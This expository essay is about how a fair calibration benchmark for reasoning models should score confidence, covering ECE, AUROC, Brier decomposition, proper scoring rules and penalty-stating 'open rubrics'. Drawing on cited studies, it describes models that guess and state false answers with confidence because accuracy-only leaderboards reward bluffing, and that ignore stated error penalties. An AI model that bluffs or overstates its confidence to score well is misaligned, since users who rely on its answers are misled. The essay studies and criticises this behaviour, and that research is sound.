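# What a fair calibration benchmark for reasoning models must measure

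## Calibration and how it is scored

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before its final answer. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes this training as reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well, and lists OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek R1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet as examples. The steps are called the model's chain of thought, and the complete record of them from one run is a reasoning trace. Reasoning models do well on questions in mathematics, programming and science, but they still get some answers wrong, and the trace behind a wrong answer can look as orderly as the trace behind a right one. A user who cannot check the answer therefore needs some other sign of how far to trust it.

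Models usually express how sure they are as a confidence, a number between 0 and 100% that comes with the answer. It helps the user only if it is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the model is right. For example, 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence should be correct. A calibration benchmark needs questions with known answers, a way to get a confidence for each of the model's answers, and a score that compares confidence with correctness. Most of the scores now in use come from meteorology and medical imaging, where people judged probability forecasts long before language models existed. These scores measure different things, so the ranking of two models can depend on which score a benchmark uses.

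### What a confidence is about, and where it comes from

Here, a confidence is a claim only that the final answer to a question is correct. The answer counts as correct even if the model made a mistake in its chain of thought and later recovered, or reached the answer by a bad route. A benchmark also has to define in advance what counts as correct. Mei and colleagues accept any answer that has the same meaning as the reference answer, whatever its wording. For free-form questions, a person or another model therefore has to judge whether the meanings match before anyone can compute a calibration score, and mistakes in that judgement affect the score.

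The event also differs from model to model. Weather forecasters in the same city predict the same rain, but two language models may give different answers to the same question, and their confidences then refer to different events.

A model's confidence can be measured in three ways. The simplest is to use stated confidence (many papers call it verbalized confidence), a probability that the model gives in words or numbers when asked. In their basic prompt, Mei and colleagues ask for an answer and a confidence between 0 and 100. In variants, they ask for a confidence at every step, or for several guesses with a confidence for each. Stated confidence requires only the model's text, which is useful because, as Mei and colleagues point out, the developers of the leading closed reasoning models generally do not give outsiders access to the model's internal probabilities. But the stated number is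 also generated text, and a training reward for correct answers alone does nothing to make it match how often the model is right.

Sampling-based methods estimate confidence from how often a model's final answers to the same question agree, rather than from the confidence it states. If 14 of 20 runs end in the same answer, that answer gets a confidence of 70%. This takes 20 runs instead of one, and it directly measures consistency, so a model that makes the same mistake every time gets 100%.

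The last option is a trained estimator, a separate small model that uses the reasoning trace or the reasoning model's internal activity to predict whether an answer is right. Training it requires questions with known outcomes, and what it learns from them may not carry over to other questions.

All three routes produce one confidence number per answer, and every score below applies to that number. The same model may get a different result if its confidence is obtained another way, so a benchmark result describes the model and the method together.

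### Calibration error

An invented example helps show what each score measures. Three models each answer 1,000 questions, and each gets 600 right. Model A assigns 60% confidence to every answer. Model B assigns 90% to 500 of its answers, of which 450 are right, and 30% to the other 500, of which 150 are right. Model C gives the same answers as B, but assigns 99% where B assigns 90%, and 95% where B assigns 30%.

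A, B and C are equally accurate, but their confidence scores differ greatly in how useful they are to a user. A gives every answer the same confidence, which matches its average accuracy but doesn't help the user choose between answers. B's scores identify 500 answers that are mostly safe to rely on. C assigns near certainty to a batch of answers, 70% of which are wrong.

The oldest of the ideas for telling such models apart is calibration itself. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, puts it in terms of weather: a forecaster is well calibrated if, of the events given a probability of 30%, the proportion that occur in the long run is 30%, and likewise for other values. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, carry the definition over to machine learning. Write $c$ for the confidence in an answer and let $y$ be 1 if the answer is right and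 0 if it is wrong. Perfect calibration then means

$$P(y = 1 \mid c = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

Nobody can check calibration exactly on a finite set of questions, because confidence can take any value and most exact values will appear once or never. The standard workaround is to group answers by confidence, often in equal bands such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and compare average confidence with accuracy in each group. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence for these groups, and for a perfectly calibrated model the plot follows the diagonal. Higher accuracy does not guarantee better calibration. Guo and colleagues used reliability diagrams to compare two image classifiers on the same dataset, a small older network with 5 layers and a newer one with 110. The newer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy,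 while the older network's confidence and accuracy nearly matched.

The expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{g} \frac{n_g}{n} \, \lvert a_g - \bar{c}_g \rvert$$

Here $n$ is the number of answers, $n_g$ the number in group $g$, $a_g$ the accuracy in that group and $\bar{c}_g$ its average confidence. Each group contributes the gap between its confidence and accuracy, weighted by its share of the answers, and the best possible score is zero.

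Model A has a single group with confidence 0.6 and accuracy 0.6, so its ECE is 0. Model B has two groups, one at 0.9 and one at 0.3, and accuracy equals confidence in both, so its ECE is also 0. For Model C the sum is

$$0.5 \times \lvert 0.90 - 0.99 \rvert + 0.5 \times \lvert 0.30 - 0.95 \rvert = 0.045 + 0.325 = 0.37.$$

ECE exposes C, but A and B tie with perfect scores. Dawid had already noted that a forecaster who always gives the long-run frequency of rain is well calibrated, and that this alone does not make the forecasts good. Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster can guarantee long-run calibration, whatever the weather turns out to be, by following a procedure that requires no knowledge of weather. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) starts from this result. A low calibration error is desirable, but it is poor evidence that the confidence contains any information about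 which answers are right.

The ECE can change with how answers are grouped by confidence. Suppose a model gives 91% confidence to 100 answers that are all right, and 99% to another 100, of which 90 are right. In separate groups, each has a gap of 9 points. In a single group from 90% to 100%, average confidence and accuracy are both 95%, so the errors cancel and the ECE is 0. The same merger leaves Model C's ECE unchanged because both of its gaps are in the same direction. Guo and colleagues suggest a variant for high-risk uses, the maximum calibration error, which takes the largest gap in any group. For C, it drops from 0.65 to 0.37 when the 95% and 99% answers share a group. An ECE is hard to interpret without its grouping rule, and it also depends on the model's accuracy and, where groups are small, on chance.

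Calibration errors can cancel between subjects as well as within a band of confidence. Suppose Model A gets 450 of 500 law questions right and 150 of 500 physics questions right. Its constant 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated over the whole set, but it is 30 points too low in law and 30 points too high in physics. Dawid's general test can detect such errors because it compares the average forecast with the actual frequency on any subset of days, provided each day is selected before its outcome is known. He gives the example of a forecaster who looks well calibrated over all days but fails on the days that follow an occurrence of the event, because the forecasts ignore how one day depends on the last. A pooled ECE over a mixed set of questions checks calibration only on the set as a whole.

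### Separation and coverage

What distinguishes B from A is that B's confidence tends to be higher on right answers than on wrong ones. The usual measure of this separation is the AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve; many papers call the property discrimination. The name comes from a plot used in signal detection, but there is a simpler reading, which Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, set out for radiologists. Pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random. The AUROC is the chance that the right one has the higher confidence, with a tie counting as half:

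$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_R \, n_W} \sum_{i \text{ right}} \; \sum_{j \text{ wrong}} s(c_i, c_j), \qquad s = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c_i > c_j \\ \tfrac{1}{2} & \text{if } c_i = c_j \\ 0 & \text{if } c_i < c_j \end{cases}$$

with $n_R$ right answers and $n_W$ wrong ones. A value of 1 means that every right answer outranks every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. In Hanley and McNeil's own example a reader rated 109 brain scans, 51 from patients with disease and 58 from patients without, on a five-step scale from definitely normal to definitely abnormal. The ratings put the pairs in the correct order 89.3% of the time, counting ties as half.

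Model A gives every answer the same confidence, so every pair is a tie and the AUROC is 0.5. Model B has 600 × 400 = 240,000 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. In 450 × 350 = 157,500 of them, the right answer has 90% confidence and the wrong one has 30%. Another 75,000 are ties, which count as half each and add 37,500. In the remaining 7,500, the wrong answer has the higher confidence. The AUROC is 195,000 / 240,000, or 0.81.

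Model C has exactly the same AUROC as B because AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, not their size, and C's 99% and 95% are in the same order as B's 90% and 30%. Dividing all of C's confidences by ten would not change its AUROC. AUROC is also undefined for a model with no wrong answers, because there are no pairs to compare, and for a model with very few wrong answers it is based on very few cases.

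Separation is what a user needs in order to be selective. Suppose the user accepts only answers whose confidence is at least some threshold $t$ and treats the rest as "I don't know". Coverage is the share of questions that still get an answer, and the quantity of interest is the accuracy on those:

$$\text{coverage}(t) = \frac{\#\{i : c_i \ge t\}}{n}, \qquad \text{accuracy}(t) = \frac{\#\{i : c_i \ge t \text{ and } y_i = 1\}}{\#\{i : c_i \ge t\}}$$

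Moving $t$ from 0 to 1 gives accuracy as a function of coverage. If the confidence score is good, accuracy rises as coverage falls. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, instead plot the error rate among accepted answers against coverage and call it the risk-coverage curve. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), a paper on scientific reasoning, reports the area under this curve, where lower is better, and the error rates at 80% and 90% coverage. These two error rates are easier to interpret than the area, since few users care about the whole range from answering nothing to answering everything.

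B is 60% accurate at full coverage and 90% accurate at half coverage. C matches this if the threshold for half coverage is between 95% and 99%. No threshold is useful for A, because it would answer either everything or nothing, and a random half of its answers would still be about 60% right.

Geifman and El-Yaniv's experiments with image classifiers show how much the confidence signal matters. They ranked the same predictions from one trained network in two ways, by the network's highest output value and by how much its output varied when parts of the network were switched off at random. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, keeping the top-ranked 60% of predictions left an error rate of 10% with the first ranking and more than 20% with the second. Geifman and El-Yaniv remark that for this purpose a confidence score only has to rank answers coherently and need not be a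 probability.

That is true only if someone can choose the threshold after looking at how the model's confidences behave. A user who takes confidence at face value might instead decide, without looking at this behavior, to rely on any answer with at least 90% confidence. That user would get 500 answers from B, of which 90% are right, and all 1,000 from C, of which 60% are right.

### The Brier score and why it is proper

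The Brier score responds both to the size of the confidences and to how they are distributed over right and wrong answers. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (c_i - y_i)^2$$

A perfect score is 0, a model that is always fully confident and always wrong gets 1, and a model that always gives 50% gets 0.25. Papers define the score differently, so their figures are not always directly comparable. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, summed the squared differences over both outcomes, rain and no rain, so his score runs from 0 to 2 and is exactly twice the one above. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, also sum over both outcomes but put a minus sign in front, so higher is better.

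Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, worried that forecasters were manipulating their forecasts to get better scores. A forecaster will report something other than what he believes if the scoring method rewards it. A scoring rule is proper if the forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability he believes. It is strictly proper if every other forecast has a worse expected score.

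The proof for the Brier score takes one line. Suppose an answer has probability $q$ of being right and the model attaches confidence $c$. The expected score is

$$q(1-c)^2 + (1-q)c^2 = (c-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The second term does not depend on $c$. The first is zero when $c = q$ and positive otherwise, so the true probability is the unique best choice.

The plain distance $\lvert c - y \rvert$, a plausible alternative to its square, fails this test. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, a confidence of 60% has an expected penalty of 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48, while a confidence of 100% has an expected penalty of only 0.40. Whenever an answer is more likely right than wrong, claiming certainty minimizes the expected penalty. Under the Brier score, the same exaggeration raises the expected penalty from 0.24 to 0.40. Brier wrote that a forecaster who puts down only zeros and ones without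 the skill to justify it is "fooling nobody but himself". Gneiting and Raftery find that the linear score also rewards exaggeration, though it is intuitively appealing to score a forecaster in proportion to the probability density placed on what happened.

A proper scoring rule never rewards a forecaster for misreporting their beliefs, but only a strictly proper rule gives them a reason to report exact probabilities. Gneiting and Raftery show that a rule that only checks whether the forecaster's most likely outcome came true is proper, but it gives the same credit for 51% as for 99%, so it isn't strictly proper. ECE is also a poor incentive because it can fail to penalize a model for discarding information. A model with all of B's information could ignore it, assign 60% to everything, and keep its perfect ECE of 0, although its Brier score would worsen from 0.15 to 0.24.

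### What the Brier score adds together

Those two figures follow from a decomposition that meteorologists worked out in the 1960s and 1970s. Put all answers with the same confidence in one group. Within group $g$ the confidence is $c_g$ and a fraction $a_g$ of the answers is right, and the algebra of the one-line proof applies again, with $a_g$ in the place of $q$. Summed over the groups it gives

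$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_g \frac{n_g}{n} (c_g - a_g)^2}_{\text{calibration}} \; + \; \underbrace{\sum_g \frac{n_g}{n} \, a_g (1 - a_g)}_{\text{refinement}}$$

The first part is similar to ECE but uses squared gaps. The second, which Foster and Hart call the refinement score, is small when each group is nearly all right or nearly all wrong. They divide forecasting into two acts, sorting days into bins and labeling each bin. Calibration depends on whether the labels are correct, while refinement depends only on the sorting and stays the same under any relabeling that keeps the bins separate. Foster and Hart think expertise lies in the sorting, so they conclude that experts should be tested by the Brier score and not by calibration alone.

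Model A has a calibration part of 0 and a refinement part of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Model B also has a calibration part of 0, and its refinement part is 0.5 × 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21 = 0.15. Model C sorts its answers exactly as B does, so its refinement part is also 0.15. Its calibration part is 0.5 × 0.09² + 0.5 × 0.65² = 0.215, which brings its total to 0.365.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy at 50% coverage | Brier score | Calibration part | Refinement part |
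|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0 | 0.50 | 60% | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
| B | 60% | 0 | 0.81 | 90% | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 |
| C | 60% | 0.37 | 0.81 | 90% | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.15 |

A benchmark that reports only accuracy ranks the three models equally. Adding ECE still leaves A and B tied, and adding only AUROC leaves B and C tied. The Brier score ranks all three, but diagnosing what is wrong with a model requires the score's two parts, not just the total.

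Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* obtains the parts another way, by comparing three sets of forecasts: the issued forecasts, the same forecasts corrected to the observed frequencies, and a constant forecast of the overall frequency. If C is the issued forecast, B is the corrected version and A is the constant one. The loss from bad labels is C's score minus B's, 0.365 − 0.15 = 0.215. The gain from sorting, which meteorologists call resolution, is A's score minus B's, 0.24 − 0.15 = 0.09. The remaining part, called uncertainty, is A's score, 0.24, which depends only on accuracy. Refinement is uncertainty minus resolution.

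The refinement part reflects separation, but unlike the AUROC, it doesn't depend on which half gets the higher label. Suppose B's labels were swapped, with 30% on the good half and 90% on the bad half. Refinement would stay at 0.15 because the labels would still separate the two halves equally well. The AUROC would fall to 0.19, and the calibration part would rise from 0 to 0.36.

The split is also exact only if all answers in a group have the same confidence. If C's 95% and 99% answers share a band, the two parts are 0.137 and 0.24, which add up to 0.377 instead of 0.365. Worse, the wide band hides C's sorting completely, so C appears to have no more separation than A. Siegert's score differences avoid the mismatch in the sum, but they still require choosing how to correct the forecasts, and a correction that merges the two values would hide the sorting just as completely.

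### Repairing a confidence, and comparing models

The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert observe that statistical correction can in principle always restore reliability, their term for calibration, but cannot improve resolution. In Foster and Hart's example, if it rained on 40% of the days with a forecast of 70%, one reads later forecasts of 70% as 40%. Histogram binning, one of several repair methods that Guo and colleagues review, does this for a neural network. It groups answers by confidence and replaces the confidence in each group with that group's accuracy on a separate set of questions. Applied to C, with groups narrow enough to separate 95% from 99%, it produces B. No such correction can turn A into B, because A gives every answer the same confidence.

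Calibration error matters to most users, so a benchmark should measure it as well as separation.

Correcting a model's miscalibrated confidence requires a record of its past answers, with known outcomes, to questions like those it will face. A person reading a single answer has no such record, so they treat a stated confidence of 95% as a 95% chance that the answer is correct.

The harm from miscalibration depends on the decision. Suppose a user relies on an answer whenever its confidence is at least $t$, gaining $1-t$ if the answer is right and losing $t$ if it is wrong. Relying on the answer is then worthwhile on average exactly when its true chance of being right is above $t$. Gneiting and Raftery describe a 1989 result by Schervish that, under mild conditions, proper scoring rules amount to weighted averages over such decisions at different thresholds. The Brier score weights all thresholds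 equally. The logarithmic score puts far more weight on thresholds near 0 and 1, and a single wrong answer at 100% confidence makes it infinite, which is awkward for models that state 100%.

At every threshold $t$, B does at least as well as A, and A does at least as well as C. At $t = 0.8$, for instance, the user relies on half of B's answers and gains, relies on none of A's and breaks even, and relies on all of C's and loses. So although C has a much better AUROC, it is never more useful than the uninformative A to someone who believes its numbers.

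The ranking of two models can change with the choice of proper scoring rule. Foster and Hart (2026) prove in *Proper Calibeating* that the split into calibration and refinement holds for every proper rule, and that forecasts whose calibration error vanishes under the Brier score are also calibrated under all bounded proper rules. Refinement rankings, however, can differ between rules. Foster and Hart construct two perfectly calibrated forecasters, one of which does at least as well as the other under the Brier score but worse under the spherical score, which is also proper. When two models sort their answers differently, their ranking can depend on which decisions the benchmark is meant to inform.

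Differences in accuracy complicate the comparison further. A model that gets 95% of its answers right and reports 95% confidence in every answer has a Brier score of 0.0475, all of which comes from the uncertainty term. This is far better than B's 0.15, although the model's confidence is as uninformative as A's. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same set of situations. Giving language models the same questions does not meet this condition, because each model's confidence is about its own answers.

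Meteorologists try to adjust for this with a skill score, which measures improvement over a reference forecast. If the reference is a constant forecast of the model's own accuracy, the skill score is 1 minus the ratio of the Brier score to the uncertainty. A and the 95% model get 0, B gets 0.375 and C gets −0.52. However, skill scores are generally not proper, even when the underlying score is. For the Brier skill score, Gneiting and Raftery cite Murphy's finding that the advantage from hedging becomes negligible as the number of forecasts grows, so this should do little harm on a benchmark with thousands of questions.

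## Accuracy leaderboards and the proposal to state the penalty for errors

Most public comparisons of language models do not use confidence. Leaderboards, which rank models by their benchmark results, usually report accuracy, the share of all questions that a model gets right. An abstention, such as "I don't know", then scores zero, the same as a wrong answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this scoring helps explain why models still hallucinate, or make plausible false statements with confidence. They also prove that the first stage of training, in which a model learns the patterns of a large body of text, leads to some such errors even if the text contains none.

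### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Suppose a model's best answer has probability $p$ of being right. Under accuracy scoring, giving that answer scores $p$ on average and abstaining scores 0, so guessing has the higher expected score whenever $p$ is above zero. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a stranger's birthday. A random date has a 1-in-365 chance of being right, while "I don't know" always scores 0. A blind guess on a four-option multiple-choice question scores 0.25 on average.

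OpenAI illustrates the effect with two of its own reasoning models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024), hired trainers wrote questions that each have one indisputable answer, and OpenAI kept a question only if a second trainer independently reached the same answer. A language model grades each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted, so the benchmark records abstentions, although many reports quote only its accuracy. OpenAI did not calculate the last column below, which subtracts one point for each error.

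| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score with a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini (listed as gpt-5-thinking-mini) | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 |

o4-mini leads GPT-5-mini by two percentage points on accuracy, but it makes almost three times as many errors. When GPT-5-mini answers, it is right 46% of the time, against 24% for o4-mini. The two models tie when the penalty for an error is about 0.04 points, and GPT-5-mini leads at any higher penalty. With a penalty of 1 point, both score below 0, the score of a program that answers "I don't know" to every question.

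A later test shows that o4-mini led because the ordinary accuracy score partly measured willingness to guess. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, ran both models on SimpleQA again and got similar results, with an accuracy of 16.0% for GPT-5-mini and 20.6% for o4-mini. When they told both models never to abstain, GPT-5-mini rose to 21.8% and o4-mini stayed near its old level at 20.2%, which reversed the order.

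The same figures suggest that GPT-5-mini had been right to abstain. The instruction cut its abstentions from 63.2% of questions to 1.5% but raised its accuracy by only 5.8 points, so about one in eleven of the extra answers was right.

### The correctness threshold

If an error costs $L$ points, a right answer earns 1 and an abstention earns 0, then an answer with probability $p$ of being right has the expected score

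$$p - L(1-p).$$

This is above zero exactly when

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

Kalai and colleagues call the value on the right the correctness threshold, $t$. Penalties of 1, 3 and 9 put it at 50%, 75% and 90%, and a penalty of 0 puts it at 0%, which is the case of plain accuracy. On a question with four options, a penalty of 1/3 makes a blind guess worth nothing on average, because the threshold is then 25%. Going the other way, a threshold $t$ needs a penalty of $t/(1-t)$. (The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 next to the 75% threshold, but the formula gives 3.)

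An examiner can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving 1 for a right answer, $t$ for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. Subtracting $t$ from each mark and dividing by $1-t$ gives the penalty version. For $t = 0.75$, the marks 1, 0.75 and 0 become 1, 0 and −3.

Apart from scale, these are also the payoffs of the earlier user who relies only on answers above a confidence threshold, so a score at one penalty measures how useful a model is to one such user. The invented models A, B and C show how much the choice of penalty matters. Suppose each of them answers only when its own confidence is above the threshold:

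| Model | Penalty 0 | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 | Penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (always 60% confident) | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| B (calibrated, separates well) | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0 |
| C (separates well, overconfident) | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |

A penalty of 1 rewards B's ability to tell good answers from bad, but it does not expose C's overconfidence, because A and C both answer everything. A penalty of 3 separates all three models. At a penalty of 9, B's 90% answers only break even, so B ties with A. A benchmark with a single penalty would miss some of these differences.

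### How popular benchmarks treat "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten benchmarks from four influential leaderboards to find out how common accuracy-only scoring is. Two leaderboards, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, collect existing benchmarks. The other two, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, each cover a single benchmark. SWE-bench tests models on fixing real software problems, and Humanity's Last Exam contains 2,500 expert-level questions. Nine of the ten benchmarks grade replies as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. These nine include two multiple-choice exams, GPQA and MMLU-Pro, and two collections of competition mathematics.

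The exception is WildBench, where a language model grades replies to real user requests on a scale from 1 to 10. Even there, "I don't know" probably earns 3 or 4 because it doesn't help the user, while a fair reply with factual errors can earn 5 or 6. Language-model graders also sometimes accept long wrong answers as correct, which can increase the reward for bluffing.

Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, finds the same pattern in four other benchmarks: MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K. Neither review covers the whole field. HELM's wider collection, for example, includes a test of social bias in which "I don't know" is often the correct answer. But the benchmarks in these reviews are among those that developers quote when they release a model, and Kalai and colleagues point out that developers also use such scores to choose training data and methods. The reviews establish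 what the scoring rewards but do not measure how many of a model's false statements it causes.

### Putting the penalty in the question

Deducting marks for errors is an old idea. Kalai and colleagues' examples include India's JEE and NEET entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT. The exam instructions state the marking scheme, so candidates can work out when a guess is worthwhile. Researchers who penalized language models for errors mostly did so without telling the model beforehand.

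Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question, which they call an open rubric. For a 75% threshold, they add a note after the question instructing the model to abstain if its probability of being right is below 75%, and stating that an abstention counts as 75% correct. For a threshold of zero, they instruct the model never to abstain and to make its best guess. Under the usual arrangement, a closed rubric, the model sees only the question.

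Stating the penalty is partly a matter of fairness. When it is hidden, a model that guesses often does best if the penalty is low, and one that often abstains does best if it is high, so the ranking depends on a number the models weren't given. Stating it lets the same model guess freely when the penalty is 0 and hold back when it is 9, so one model may be best at every setting. Ideally the penalty would match the harm an error does, but that harm varies by user and task, and developers would probably not agree on it. Kalai and colleagues reply that stating the threshold makes the grading objective even if the number is arbitrary.

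A test that states the penalty for errors checks for what "Why Language Models Hallucinate" calls behavioral calibration. At each threshold, a behaviorally calibrated model answers when its chance of being right is above the threshold and abstains otherwise. An examiner can check this by comparing right answers and errors across thresholds, without asking the model how confident it is.

### The experiment on SimpleQA

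The 2026 paper tests whether open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt a method that reduces hallucinations. The method is a consistency check. The model answers a question twice, independently, and then judges whether its answers agree. If they do, it returns the first one, and if not, it abstains. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues gave all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to four frontier reasoning models: Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

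They ran each model with and without the check, under a closed rubric and under open rubrics with penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. Abstaining is pointless under an open rubric with a penalty of 0, so there the check instead had the model compare its two answers and return the better one. The scores for penalties of 0 and 1 were as follows.

| Model | Closed, penalty 0 (accuracy) | Closed, penalty 1 | Open, penalty 0 | Open, penalty 1 |
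|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| with check | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| with check | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| with check | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| with check | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.17 |

Under ordinary accuracy scoring, the check lowers every model's score. Gemini 3 Pro falls from 0.71 to 0.61, so a developer who cared only about its leaderboard position would leave the check out. But the check also cuts Gemini's error rate (the difference between the first two columns) from 28% to 9%, avoiding almost two errors for each right answer lost. When the question states the scoring rule, the check raises the score of all four models at all four penalties.

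Both the deduction and stating the rule contribute to that result. At a penalty of 1, the check already helps under the closed rubric, so deducting marks favors it even if the model doesn't know about the deduction. Based on the rounded figures, any deduction above about half a point would favor the check for all four models. Stating the rule makes the difference at a penalty of 0, but there the check picks the better of two attempts instead of abstaining, which unsurprisingly raises accuracy. The experiment therefore supports penalties more directly than it supports telling the model about them.

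Other parts of the table support telling the model the penalty. Without the check, every model scores higher at a penalty of 1 when it is told the rule, and Grok 4 gains the most, rising from 0.02 to 0.22. Under the closed rubric, Claude Opus 4.5 abstains on about a third of the questions and trails GPT-5 by 12 points in accuracy. When an open rubric makes it clear that both models should always guess, the gap shrinks to 4 points. An accuracy ranking therefore compares the models' knowledge better under an open rubric, even with no penalty.

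At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, although the question told them when to abstain. They would have done better by never answering. A score is negative exactly when the accuracy of the answers given is below the threshold, which is 75% at a penalty of 3 and 90% at a penalty of 9. Kalai and colleagues take the negative scores as a sign of strong overconfidence.

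These scores are somewhat lower than they would be on typical questions, because OpenAI selected most of SimpleQA's questions from those that GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 had answered wrongly. OpenAI also estimates that about 3% of the questions are faulty, for instance because they are ambiguous or websites disagree on the answer. High penalties magnify the effect of such faults. A model that answered every question correctly, but whose answers differed from the official ones on 3% of the questions, would score 0.97 on accuracy and only 0.70 at a penalty of 9.

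### Whether models follow a stated penalty

An open rubric works only if a model can apply its rule when deciding whether to answer. The four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose, though not enough. Other tests have found a weaker response.

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told models the penalty for a wrong answer, which ranged from 0.1 to 100 points. The questions required reasoning as well as knowledge and came from Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The models answered almost every question, even when the penalty for an error was 100 times the reward for a right answer. Explicitly telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made hardly any difference.

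Wang and colleagues also asked the models to state their confidence and then applied the correct threshold to it themselves. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, this raised GPT-5-mini's average score from −0.54 to −0.09, on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. The stated confidences contained information that the model had not used when deciding whether to answer. But none of the ten models reached zero, the score for always abstaining, so the confidences were still too high.

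The wording of the offer to abstain can matter much more than the threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, gave the rubric of Kalai and colleagues to 12 versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of the questions on average. Adding one line telling them to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain" raised this to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased abstention but reduced it, by 5.5 points without that line and by less than one point with it.

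Moon also checked whether models were consistent on individual questions. A model with fixed confidence in its answer should never decline a question at a low threshold and then answer it at a higher one. On average, models broke this rule on 13.5% of the questions, and one model broke it on 40%.

We cannot infer how the latest frontier models behave from these small models, most of which are not reasoning models. But Moon's results show that a high abstention rate is poor evidence that a model is weighing the penalty. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) describes a test in which 11 frontier models were told to maximize the expected reward, with penalties of up to 100 points. Moon reports that the stated penalties changed abstention only partly. Moon also cites an experiment in which GPT-4o declined 47% of the questions even though it was told to answer whenever it was more than 10% sure.

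A poor score under an open rubric can therefore have several causes. The model may know little, it may misjudge its chances, or it may judge them well and fail to apply the rule. Moon recommends reporting how often a model abstains, whether its decisions respond to the threshold, and which questions it chooses to answer. A simpler method for a calibration benchmark is to collect a confidence with each answer and apply the thresholds afterwards, as Wang and colleagues did. The result then doesn't depend on the model's skill at following the rule, but it also doesn't measure whether the model holds back when it is unsure, which users care about.

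### What the answer-or-abstain format leaves out

People who ask a chatbot a question rarely say how sure it should be before it answers. Kalai and colleagues concede that closed rubrics, which don't tell the model the penalty for errors, are therefore closer to real use. In their table, at a penalty of 1, GPT-5 scored 0.18 when told the penalty and 0.05 when not, and the lower figure is the better guide for a user who simply asks. They suggest that closed tests could also measure whether a model recognizes by itself how serious an error would be, but the examiner would first have to quantify different harms, which is difficult. A benchmark could report scores both with and without the penalty stated, since the closed answers need to be collected only once and can be rescored at any penalty.

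A single decision to answer or abstain also reveals little about a model's confidence. If a model answers a question at a threshold of 75% and abstains at 90%, its confidence lies between the two. The three thresholds above zero in the SimpleQA experiment sort answers into at most four bands, and each threshold needs a new run of the whole benchmark. A stated confidence of 82% is more precise and comes from a single run.

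Kalai and colleagues give two reasons for preferring decisions to probabilities. Probabilities can make replies unnatural, such as when a model says it is 1/365 certain of a birthday, and calibration error can be a misleading measure of hallucination. A model that answers every question wrongly with 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero, while one that is always right with 0% confidence has the worst possible error. Both examples are correct, but they only show that a benchmark shouldn't rely on calibration error alone. It can still collect confidences and use them to compute a penalty score at any threshold. The model that is always wrong would then score 0, because its user would ignore every answer.

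Sorting replies into right, wrong and abstained is also crude. A slightly wrong date counts the same as an invented person, and hedged guesses and requests for clarification fit none of the three categories. Kalai and colleagues call this a "false trichotomy" but reply that it is still better than a false dichotomy that leaves out "I don't know".

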